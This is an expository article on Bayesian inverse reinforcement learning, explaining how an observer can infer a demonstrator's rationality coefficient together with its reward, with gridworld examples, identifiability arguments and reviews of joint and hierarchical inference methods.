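# Inferring a demonstrator's rationality together with their reward

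## Reward inference and the assumed demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person or another computer program. The result is a reward function, which gives each state or action a number measuring how good it is for the demonstrator. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under its present name in 1998, and control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, according to Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function is useful because it still applies when the situation changes. With a person's reward function, a robot can plan a new route after the furniture is moved, which it couldn't do if it had only copied the person's movements.

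Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. Someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee or may not have seen the sign. The assumption is a demonstrator model, a rule that turns a reward function into probabilities of actions. If the rule is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too, and the error may not be visible in the calculation.

### A small navigation problem

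IRL usually models the demonstrator's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The observer typically knows everything except the reward function.

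*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with a three-by-three grid of nine states. The demonstrator starts at the top left. The top right tile is worth 10 and ends the run. The top middle tile is unsafe and worth −30, so a sensible demonstrator goes around it by moving down, right, right and up.

The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that rewards arrive on entering a tile, and that the other tiles give no reward. From the start, stepping down has a value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, because the demonstrator reaches the goal on the fourth move. Stepping right has a value of −30 + 0.9 × 10 = −21. Walking into an outer wall leaves the demonstrator in place and wastes one move, so its value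 is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56.

An observer has to infer the rewards of 10 and −30 from the demonstrator's moves. Bajgar and colleagues ran their algorithm on 50 steps of demonstration in this grid and found that the goal tile's reward stayed ambiguous. It could be positive, or mildly negative if the other tiles were also negative. A demonstrator who heads for the exit may like the exit or may want to get away from the other tiles.

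### The Bayesian posterior and the Boltzmann rule

Early IRL methods picked one reward function out of the many that fit. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep all of them and give each a probability. With R for the reward function and D for the demonstrations, a list of states and the actions taken there, Bayes' theorem gives

p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

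The prior p(R) expresses what the observer believed about the reward beforehand. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward, and this is where the demonstrator model enters. Ramachandran and Amir chose a rule in which better actions are exponentially more probable:

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s, and the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of this expression over every observed step. A demonstrator who follows the rule is Boltzmann-rational. The number β is the rationality coefficient: at 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimum. For the starting tile of the grid, the rule gives these probabilities:

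| β | Step down (best) | Walk into a wall | Step onto the unsafe tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 51% | 49% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

This rule assumes that a demonstrator often makes mistakes that lose little reward and very rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot, which may not be true of people.

Ramachandran and Amir conceded in a footnote that the probability of the evidence should be conditioned on β too, but found it simpler to treat β as a fixed parameter. Much of the later literature does the same. Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses 100 for demonstrations without errors, and the earlier studies it reviews used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues used 3 by default in their 2024 experiments.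 Katupilla and Lakshminath's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) infers how many different reward functions lie behind a pooled set of demonstrations, but gives every demonstrator a β of 5. Other methods omit β from the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). β is also typically a constant in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues' *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

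These figures cannot be compared directly across papers, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for a closely related rule. Within one problem, though, the choice of β matters a good deal. The demonstrator in the grid might slip once and walk into the upper wall. Under the true reward, that move has a probability of 9% if β is 3, 0.07% if β is 10, and less than one in 10³¹ if β is 100. An observer who assumes β is 100 will almost rule out the true reward after this single slip and favour some other reward under which staying in the corner was right.

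Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, while the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions. Brown and Niekum measured the effect on 200 random gridworlds, with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. They used the posterior to compute an upper bound on how much a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) would lose compared with the best possible one. The bounds were highly accurate for β above 1 and up to 10, but at 50 they often fell below the true loss.

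### Misspecification, calibration and identifiability

A demonstrator model is misspecified when the true demonstrator behaves in a way that no setting of the model can reproduce. For example, a near-sighted demonstrator in the grid might plan only two moves ahead. At the start, this person can see that stepping right is bad but cannot see the goal by the safe route, so they have no preference between stepping down and bumping into a wall. One tile below the goal, the same person goes straight to it every time. Matching the indifference at the start would require a β of 0, and even then the model would wrongly predict a step onto the unsafe tile a quarter of the time. Matching the certainty near the goal would require an infinite β. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated short-horizon demonstrators like this one, and it still came closer to the true reward than the older algorithm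 they compared it with. A misspecified model can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't show whether its stated confidence is reliable.

Models of human demonstrators are usually misspecified. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) observe that the usual models, including Boltzmann rationality, are all far simpler than the relation between people's preferences and their behaviour. For example, a demonstrator may still be learning the task, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

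A method is calibrated if its 90% credible sets, the ranges to which it assigns a probability of 90%, contain the true reward 90% of the time. In a 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random gridworlds of 64 tiles each. The true reward fell inside the 90% interval in 88.8% of states for a slow sampling method used as a reference, 90.1% for their own faster approximation, and 52.1% for an older approximation called AVRIL. The simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational with β at 2, so AVRIL's overconfidence came from its approximations and not from a wrong model of the demonstrator. For the same reason, the good scores show only that the computation works when the demonstrator model is right.

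A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who shows a robot where to put a vase by placing it in the middle of a table. The vase may belong in the middle, or above a particular cup. More demonstrations will settle this if the cup's position changes from one to the next. If the cup always stands in the same place, further demonstrations will fit both explanations equally well, and any difference in the probabilities the observer assigns to them will come from the prior.

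Some failures of identifiability are harmless. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward shifts all action values by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities do not change. This does not hold in a task with an exit. If 5 is added to the reward of every tile in the grid, the demonstrator does better to wander forever than to reach the goal. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the optimal behaviour, so researchers commonly fix the reward's scale by convention. Brown and Niekum, for instance, set the sum of the absolute reward weights to 1.

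Constant rewards are more awkward because every behaviour is optimal under them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a declared amount, and uses no probabilistic model of the demonstrator. The constant reward meets this condition, so the method needs additional criteria to exclude it. Declaring the amounts also requires some prior knowledge of how good the demonstrators are.

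### Averaging over the demonstrator

If the observer does not know how rational the demonstrator is, the Bayesian course is to treat that as a further unknown. Let φ stand for the demonstrator parameters, meaning everything unknown in the demonstrator model apart from the reward. The joint posterior over both is p(R, φ | D) ∝ p(D | R, φ) p(R, φ). Integrating over φ, or summing if φ takes only a few values, leaves a distribution over rewards alone:

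p(R | D) ∝ ∫ p(D | R, φ) p(R, φ) dφ

This step is called marginalizing. A reward now scores well if it explains the behaviour under some reasonably probable kind of demonstrator, and the observer no longer has to assume one kind in advance.

In the grid, suppose the observer is unsure only whether the top middle tile is dangerous (−30) or harmless (0), and gives each possibility 50%. The demonstrator's first move is a step right, onto that tile. With β fixed at 3, this step has a probability of 88% if the tile is harmless and about one in 10³⁷ if it is dangerous, so the observer becomes almost certain that the tile is harmless. If the observer instead allows a 10% chance that the demonstrator moves at random (β = 0), the result changes. A random mover steps right 25% of the time whatever the reward, so the step has an overall probability of 2.5% if the tile is dangerous and 81% if it is harmless.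 The posterior probability of danger is then 3%, which is still low, but a cautious robot could act on it.

The 3% figure depends heavily on the prior over φ. An observer who initially gave random movement a 50% probability would put the probability of danger at 18% after the same single step. The figure also depends on which kinds of demonstrator the observer considered. If ten runs all begin with a step onto the tile, random movement explains them very poorly, and even the observer who allowed for it puts the probability of danger below one in a million. Yet a demonstrator who consistently mistakes the dangerous tile for a safe one would also begin every run this way, and neither setting of β covers that demonstrator.

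Researchers have therefore included different things in φ. The simplest choice is a noise level, a single unknown β. Others let the noise level vary. Kim and colleagues cite methods that estimate each demonstrator's expertise, and Horter and colleagues adjust β for each judgment according to how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. Varying the noise level still doesn't account for systematic errors. For those, φ has to include the type of bias and its strength, or the planning depth of someone like the near-sighted demonstrator above. In the most general case, φ is the whole planner, the function from rewards to behaviour, which includes all of a demonstrator's rationality and bias. Horter and colleagues mention attempts to learn people's decision procedures directly, which often went better when the researchers built in known biases.

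Enlarging φ makes the model more likely to include the true demonstrator, but it also adds ways for a wrong reward, paired with a suitable irrationality, to fit the data as well as the right one. If the planner is left entirely unconstrained, an impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two rewards. The integral has the same formula and yields a probability distribution however large φ is. Whether that distribution can be trusted depends on which demonstrators φ includes, which pairs of reward and irrationality can be distinguished from the data, and how much of the answer comes from the prior.

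## Inferring one rationality level with the reward

The smallest extension of a fixed demonstrator model is to infer one more number, the rationality coefficient β, together with the reward. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so an observer can measure β only after fixing the scale of the reward by convention. This is also why a wrong β does no harm in some studies but ruins the results of others.

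### Why only the product matters

Take any task and multiply all its rewards by the same positive number c. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. If Q solves this equation for the reward R, then cQ solves it for cR, because multiplying several values by c also multiplies their maximum by c. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and Q, so a demonstrator with coefficient β and reward R makes every choice with the same probability as one with coefficient β/c and reward cR. In the three-by-three grid, a β of 3 with rewards of 10 and −30 gives an 82% chance of stepping down from the start, and so does a β of 1.5 with rewards of 20 and −60.

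Optimal action values assume perfect choices after the present step, even though the demonstrator is choosing noisily now. Many papers use soft action values instead, which allow for noise in later choices and include a bonus for randomness. The value of a state is then (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, b)) and no longer the largest Q. Putting this into the Bellman equation and multiplying by β gives

βQ(s, a) = βR(s, a) + γ E[log Σ exp(βQ(s′, b))]

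β and R appear in this equation only as the product βR, so that product determines βQ and every choice probability. This result depends on the factor 1/β in the soft value. Ghosal and colleagues instead give the randomness bonus a weight of 1 at every β, and under their formula the equivalence is no longer exact.

Someone who badly wants coffee but chooses carelessly walks into the café as often as someone who mildly wants coffee and chooses carefully, so an observer cannot tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

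The lost scale matters when an observer has to compare rewards between people, though it usually doesn't matter for planning. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), a planner learns several agents' costs from their preferences and has to weigh those costs against one another. The planner can recover only the product of each agent's β and cost parameters from the preferences, so it estimates β separately and divides by it. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to the error in β divided by the estimated β, so the same absolute error in β can distort the cost estimates more when the agent is less rational.

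### When a wrong β does harm

If the reward may take any size, its inferred scale can compensate for a wrong β. An observer who assumes a β of 5 for a demonstrator whose β is 1 infers rewards one fifth as large as the true ones and predicts the same behaviour. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits reward-based value models to the actions of language-model agents before and after they reason, to measure a gap between the agents' beliefs and their actions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with several values of β, the sharpness of the predicted choices and the numerical scale of the values changed, but the gap shrank after reasoning at every setting, and they kept β at 1.

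Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe the same trade-off in terms of the reward. The higher β is, the smaller the differences between rewards needed to explain an expert's choices. They then rescale the inferred rewards to fit known bounds, which leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Their method also starts from a Gaussian prior over the reward weights, which makes large rewards improbable but not impossible. The assumed β therefore still influences how far the demonstrations can move the weights from their starting values.

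The harm from a wrong β comes from a firm limit on the reward's size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, assumes that the length of the weight vector is below a known constant. A wrong β is then harmless only if the rescaled reward that compensates for it is also within that limit.

For example, a demonstrator might choose between options that differ in two features, such as speed and comfort. The demonstrator takes the faster option 88% of the time when the options differ by one unit of speed, and the more comfortable option 73% of the time when the options differ by one unit of comfort. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities) are 2 for speed and 1 for comfort. Under the Boltzmann rule, they equal β times the weight on each feature, so βw₁ = 2 and βw₂ = 1.

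An observer who assumes a β of 5 and lets the weights take any size will infer weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and correctly conclude that speed matters twice as much as comfort. Now suppose the observer requires the weights to have unit length, so that their squares add up to 1. The weights 0.4 and 0.2 are no longer allowed, and the observer has to distort their ratio. With unlimited data and equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the best-fitting weights are:

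| Assumed β | Weight on speed | Weight on comfort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 2.24 (correct) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 4.3 |

The two wrong values of β are off by the same factor, but the overestimate distorts the ratio of the weights far more. With β set to 5, unit-length weights predict a more consistent demonstrator than the one observed. The demonstrator already made few errors on speed, so predicting even fewer there worsens the fit least. The inferred weights therefore shift toward speed, and comfort looks almost unimportant.

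### Underestimating and overestimating rationality

Ghosal and colleagues argue that this asymmetry holds in general. Their two results on overestimates are described above. Their proposition about underestimates is that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every assumed β, meaning no other reward makes the observed choices more probable.

This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose option A is better than B by 0.5 under the true reward and by 1 under a rival reward, and an optimal demonstrator picks A. At any finite β above 0, this choice is more probable under the rival reward than under the true one. A weaker claim does hold, because as β falls towards 0, all rewards predict the same random behaviour and the posterior returns to the prior. An observer who badly underestimates β therefore learns too little from the demonstrations, whereas one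 who overestimates it can become confident in a false conclusion.

The simulations in the same paper are consistent with the weaker claim. Ghosal and colleagues used gridworlds of 100 tiles in four colours, with a reward for each colour and unit-length reward weights. They measured regret, the loss from planning with the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is no better than acting at random. An observer who always assumed a β of 1 had much higher regret than one who knew the true β when the demonstrators were noisier than assumed. When the demonstrators were more rational than assumed, the inferred rewards were further from the true values, but the two observers had similar regret.

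In an August 2026 experiment, Bajgar and colleagues found that the amount of data also matters. They chose four values of β that produced distinct behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal, and trained their method on each kind of demonstrator with each assumed value. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the probability the learned model gave to the truly best action, compared with the demonstrator's own probability for it. With little data, the method did best when they set β to underestimate the demonstrator's rationality. With more data, using the right β became more important, though a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

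The experiment measures predicted actions, so it doesn't show how accurate the stated uncertainty about the reward is when β is wrong. The prior over rewards also had a fixed width, which limited how much the reward's scale could change to compensate for the error in β. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring β jointly with the action values to future work.

Deliberately setting β low is crude protection against erratic demonstrators, because it also makes the observer learn slowly from people who choose well. Inferring β would let the observer trust consistent demonstrators more than erratic ones.

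### Fixing the scale makes β measurable

The restriction that made a wrong β harmful also lets an observer infer the right one. In the example of speed and comfort, the choices determine βw₁ = 2 and βw₂ = 1. If the weights must have unit length, β is the length of the vector (2, 1), which is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing the vector by β gives weights of 0.89 and 0.45.

The value of 2.24 depends on the convention for scaling the weights as well as on the person. If the weights must sum to 1 instead, the same choices give a β of 3 and weights of 0.67 and 0.33. An inferred β therefore measures how consistently someone chooses relative to a reward of standard size, and it can rank demonstrators within one study.

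Reversing the signs to give a β of −2.24 and weights of −0.89 and −0.45 produces exactly the same probabilities. These values describe a person who dislikes both speed and comfort and systematically picks the option they like less. Observers exclude such a person by requiring β to be positive, an assumption about people that no amount of choice data could confirm.

In tasks with several steps, the demonstrator's choices leave more than the scale of the reward undetermined. An observer can add an amount to the reward in one state and subtract a matching amount in the states before it without changing those choices. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), a method for sorting unlabelled demonstrations into groups, describes all the pairs of reward and noise level that lead to the same policy. It then adds two conventions that select a single pair, which makes both the reward and β identifiable. Centring the rewards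 in each state removes the freedom to shift reward between states, and requiring unit length fixes the common scale of reward and noise.

The exception is a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random, because the centred reward is then zero everywhere and can't be rescaled to unit length. Random behaviour is equally consistent with a person who doesn't care about the outcome and one who cares but can't act on that preference.

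These results assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities in every relevant situation. If the demonstrator had only chosen between options that differed in speed, not comfort, the observer would know only that βw₁ is 2. A β of 2 would fit if only speed mattered to the demonstrator, and a β of 20 would fit if the weight on speed were 0.1 and comfort mattered far more. So even with the scale fixed, the observer could not tell a careless person who cares only about speed from a careful one who hardly cares about it.

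### How inconsistent choices reveal a low β

Averaging over β works because a demonstrator's choices are evidence about noise as well as about the reward. Suppose an observer assigns a 50% probability to option A being better than B by 1, and 50% to B being better than A by 1. The demonstrator chooses between them 12 times, picking A 7 times and B 5 times.

Under the Boltzmann rule, each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. Seven choices of A and five of B leave a factor of e^(2β). If the observer has fixed β at 5, the odds in favour of A are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the observer is almost certain that A is better even though the choices were split nearly evenly. If β is 0.3, the odds are e^0.6, or 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 65%.

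The observer can instead infer β along with the reward, starting with equal prior probability on β = 5 and β = 0.3. A demonstrator with β = 5 picks the worse option only about once in 150 choices, whichever option is worse. A split of seven to five requires at least five such mistakes in 12 choices, so the probability that β is 5 drops to about one in 35 million. Almost all the weight in the average then falls on β = 0.3, and the probability that A is better is about 65%.

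The same calculation for other data gives these probabilities that A is better:

| Choices of A | β fixed at 5 | β fixed at 0.3 | Averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 99.3% | 57% | 78% |
| 7 of 12 | 99.995% | 65% | 65% |
| 12 of 12 | practically 100% | 97% | 99.996% |

After twelve choices of A in a row, the averaging observer concludes that β is very probably 5 and becomes nearly certain about the reward, while the observer with β fixed at 0.3 stays more doubtful than the evidence warrants. After one choice, the averaging observer has learned nothing about β, so its answer of 78% is the midpoint between the two fixed-β answers, and a different prior over β would change it.

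The example also relies on a fixed scale, since both hypotheses put the difference between A and B at exactly 1. An observer who kept β at 5 but allowed a difference of any size would estimate from the seven-to-five split that A is better by only about 0.07. This small difference would explain the inconsistency, and the high β would do little harm.

### Joint inference in a navigation task

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, apply this to people who steer a robot by remote control. Their demonstrator model uses soft action values. They call the noise level expertise and write β for the temperature, so this report gives the reciprocals of their values, and higher numbers mean better drivers.

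In their simulations, the robot crosses a map with preferred roads, slow-down areas, busy areas and zones to avoid. The reward has five weights, one for path length and one for each kind of zone. The simulated drivers had a β of 100 or 11 (high expertise), 2 or 1 (medium), or 0.2 or 0.1 (low). The researchers required the weights to add up to 1, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong β, and β was identifiable in principle.

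The simpler of their two methods starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining one set of reward weights with one β. After each observed drive, the method uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of every candidate. Summing these probabilities over β gives the probability of each set of weights. The researchers simulated 300 cases by combining five maps, five runs per map, four lists with 5 to 20 sets of weights, and the three levels of expertise. Each case had 20 drives.

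Joint inference recovered the demonstrators' preferences well. When the researchers instead fixed β at a wrong value, regret was about 100 times larger. They deliberately took that value from a different expertise group, so it was off by a factor of 5 to 1,000. The joint method's list also always included the correct pair. The comparison shows that a badly wrong β can ruin the inferred reward, but it doesn't measure how much joint inference improves on a sensible default.

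Conversely, when the researchers fixed the preferences at wrong values and inferred only expertise, the estimates were often too high or too low. For example, a person who competently pursues an unexpected goal can look like a beginner.

The expertise group was usually clear after five drives, while good estimates of the preferences took about 15. Regret was already close to zero after about ten drives, because slightly different weights often lead to the same route. It was hard to tell a β of 0.2 from 0.1 even after 20 drives, because both kinds of driver behave almost at random. The estimates improved with up to 40 drives.

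Results were worse when the true demonstrator was missing from the list. For lists with 20 sets of weights, the error in estimated expertise tripled and regret was about six times larger. Adding candidates helped in these cases. When the true demonstrator was already on the list, adding candidates slightly increased regret, probably because the longer list contained more wrong preferences that produce similar drives. Both effects of adding candidates were weak.

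To avoid a fixed list, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also built a sampling method that moves in small steps through a fine grid of weights and noise levels, favouring combinations that explain the drives well. In 100 further cases where the truth was not on the list, the list method had about 2.5 times the regret of the sampling method, but the sampling method took about four times as long to run. The sampling method needed around 20 drives before it reliably matched or beat the list method. It also lets each weight range from 0 to 1 instead of forcing the weights to a standard size, so its estimate of expertise depends more on the priors over the weights and the noise level.

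The researchers applied the list method to six people from an earlier study. Each had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on a simulated warehouse map and then steered a robot through it once. The list combined 19 sets of weights with five noise levels. The method inferred a β of around 3.4 for three people and around 1 for the other three. One of the less expert drivers took 176 steps, with 40 moves against the marked road directions. A near-perfect driver with the same inferred preferences would take 110 steps and make no such moves.

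The results are plausible, but nobody knew these people's true preferences, so the study could not check whether the method had separated skill from preference correctly. One driver's data show the difficulty. The route was about as good as those of the more expert group, yet the method estimated a β of only about 1.1. The posterior had two peaks because the single drive fitted both a skilled driver who didn't care about using the preferred roads and an unskilled driver who didn't care about avoiding restricted areas. The average weights, 0.27 for roads and 0.06 for restricted areas, lean towards the unskilled driver. A robot that used only these averages would have lost the most useful information in the joint posterior, which is that there were two explanations.

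### Fitting β on known rewards

In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β before inferring the unknown reward. They gave the simulated demonstrator four randomly chosen rewards that the observer also knew, and collected five responses for each. With the rewards known, finding the β that makes these 20 responses most probable is an easy one-dimensional search. They then kept this β fixed while inferring an unknown reward from five new responses.

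The observer never holds a joint posterior over β and the unknown reward, so this is not marginalization, and the second stage discards any remaining uncertainty about β. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could fit β to behaviour under an unknown reward by averaging over the reward, but they did not test this. Their experiments measure how much it helps to know β well. Joint inference can match that benefit only if β can be estimated equally well from the demonstrations alone.

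For truly Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the procedure worked almost perfectly. The average error in β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three kinds of response: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and stops, where a person halts the robot partway. Regret was nearly the same with the fitted β as with the true one. When the demonstrators were very noisy, regret was much lower with the fitted β than with the default of 1.

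### Biased demonstrators and a good fit that failed

The next experiments used demonstrators that no value of β describes correctly. Each followed the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, but applied it to distorted values. Myopic demonstrators discounted the future too heavily. Demonstrators with an extremal bias cared about the most intense moment of a trajectory more than the total. Optimistic or pessimistic demonstrators misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Ghosal and colleagues compared an observer with β at the default of 1, an observer with a fitted β, and an oracle that knew the exact bias.

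Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias. When demonstrators had both biases at medium strength, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, though the error margins of the last two overlap widely. Fitting β did not reduce regret for optimism, and the gap to the oracle was often large for the other biases too. In another test with myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought regret closer to the fitted result, and raising it to 5 increased regret. So at least part of the benefit came from no longer overestimating how reliable the demonstrators were.

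Ghosal and colleagues then asked when fitting β could be expected to work. They found that the inferred rewards can be worse than the oracle's even when the Boltzmann model fits the biased behaviour closely and the fitted β stays about the same from one reward to another. This happened with strongly myopic demonstrators, whose discount factor was 0.1. Their fitted β barely varied, and the difference between their actual and predicted behaviour was close to zero.

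This happened because the model fitted the behaviour almost equally well under every candidate reward. An observer can learn the true reward only if it explains the behaviour better than the other candidates do, which a good fit alone doesn't guarantee. In the extreme case where β is 0, every reward predicts the same random choices, so all of them would fit a random walker perfectly and the observer would learn nothing. The oracle did better on the strongly myopic demonstrators because it modelled their short horizon, so their behaviour contained information about the reward that the Boltzmann model could not extract.

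Strong optimism and pessimism led to the same failure, but here all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly. An observer who checked how well the model fits would notice this problem but would miss the one with the myopic demonstrators. It is more useful to check whether the candidate rewards all fit about equally well, as they did in both cases.

### Choosing what to ask

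An observer who can choose between kinds of evidence also needs β to decide what to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, which is a choice among all possible trajectories, is more informative than a comparison between two trajectories if the person is highly rational, but not if the person is very noisy. This is true even when the person is equally noisy in both tasks. A noisy demonstrator will often produce a trajectory that would be about equally good under many different rewards. With a comparison, the observer can select two trajectories that differ in exactly the respect that is still uncertain, so even a noisy answer gives evidence about it.

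A wrong β can therefore lead the observer both to ask for the wrong kind of evidence and to misread the answers. In one simulation, the demonstrators had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default assumed 1 for all three. Using the correct values to choose the questions was particularly important because the default underrated the comparisons. When the default instead overestimated all three levels and demonstrations were the most reliable, the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

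Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person received five rewards, shown as points for each tile colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person was too slow. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers inferred each reward using a β fitted on that person's responses for the other four.

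Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), since people answered them almost optimally and the default β was already adequate. The improvement was clearest when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001).

These are real human errors, and the Boltzmann model with a fitted β handled them better than the default did. But the study has only 35 trials from seven people, all in one small game, and the researchers gave the participants the point values to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving someone a known reward may be difficult in other settings, and they caution against treating all human behaviour as noisy rationality with some β.

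Even their best results required a separate β for each kind of response. A single β may be too coarse even within one kind of response, because a demonstrator may attend carefully to one feature of the reward and neglect another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore uses a separate coefficient for each feature.

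## Rationality that differs between people and situations

Demonstrations often come from several people, and some people choose more carefully than others. If an observer fits one β to all of them, the careless ones get too much influence on the inferred reward relative to the careful ones. Inferring a separate β for each person avoids this, but works badly when each person has given only a few demonstrations. A hierarchical model is a compromise in which everyone shares one reward but each person has their own demonstrator parameters, drawn from a population distribution that the observer also infers.

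Let φᵢ stand for the parameters of person i, Dᵢ for that person's demonstrations, and η for the parameters of the population distribution, such as its mean and spread. The joint posterior is

p(R, φ₁, …, φ_N, η | D) ∝ p(R) p(η) Π p(Dᵢ | R, φᵢ) p(φᵢ | η)

The product runs over all N people. Marginalizing over η and every φᵢ leaves a distribution over rewards.

The population distribution lets the observer judge each person partly by the others. In the simplest case, where all the distributions are normal, the estimate for one person is a weighted average of the estimate from their own data and the population mean. The weight on their own data is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the variance of the estimate from that person's data alone. Suppose β varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. If someone has made only a few choices, and the estimate from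 their data has a standard deviation of 2, their data get a weight of 0.2. If more choices reduce that standard deviation to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.8.

Such a model can separate errors from the reward only where the errors differ between people, because an error that everyone makes looks like part of the shared reward.

### A prior on how close to optimal people are

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a more general hierarchical model than the one above. Each demonstration has its own β and its own reward, both drawn from population distributions that the observer infers. The model can describe one expert doing several tasks or several experts with different preferences doing the same task. The rewards of all states must add up to 1, which fixes the scale and separates the reward from β.

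The hierarchical model was tested on random tasks, each with one 50-step demonstration from a simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose β was between 2 and 8. With 20 tasks, it led to better policies than a model that assumed the same reward across all tasks. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, because more tasks gave a better estimate of the population distribution.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf nevertheless considered the Boltzmann rule awkward and hard to justify. They found it more natural to state a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is, without saying which mistakes the demonstrator makes. Their second method first infers a distribution over policies from the observed actions alone. For each policy and candidate reward, it then computes the shortfall, the most that the policy loses compared with the best policy from any starting state. The method places the prior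 on a limit δ to this shortfall. For a given δ, it divides the probability among all rewards under which the policy's shortfall is below δ. It then averages over δ and the policies.

For example, a policy might have a shortfall of 0 under reward A, 0.5 under reward B and 2 under reward C. Under an exponential prior with rate 1, the probability that δ exceeds x is e^(−x). The probability that δ is below 0.5 is then 39%, and only A qualifies. The probability that δ is between 0.5 and 2 is 47%, which A and B share equally. The remaining 14% is shared equally by all three. Adding up the shares gives A 67%, B 28% and C 5%.

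Unlike methods in which the observer declares a maximum loss, this approach treats δ as unknown and averages over it. It still doesn't exclude the constant reward, which qualifies at every δ, so no other candidate with the same prior weight can rank above it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also prove that the error from using only K sampled policies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. This bound applies to the accuracy of the computation, not to whether the prior on δ suits real people.

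### A bias and a noise level for each person

People can also differ in what they mistakenly pursue. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) describes a method called IRLEED, in which the shared reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ. Person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses with a rationality coefficient βᵢ. A driver with a large εᵢ consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal, while a low βᵢ makes a driver's choices erratic even when the goal is right.

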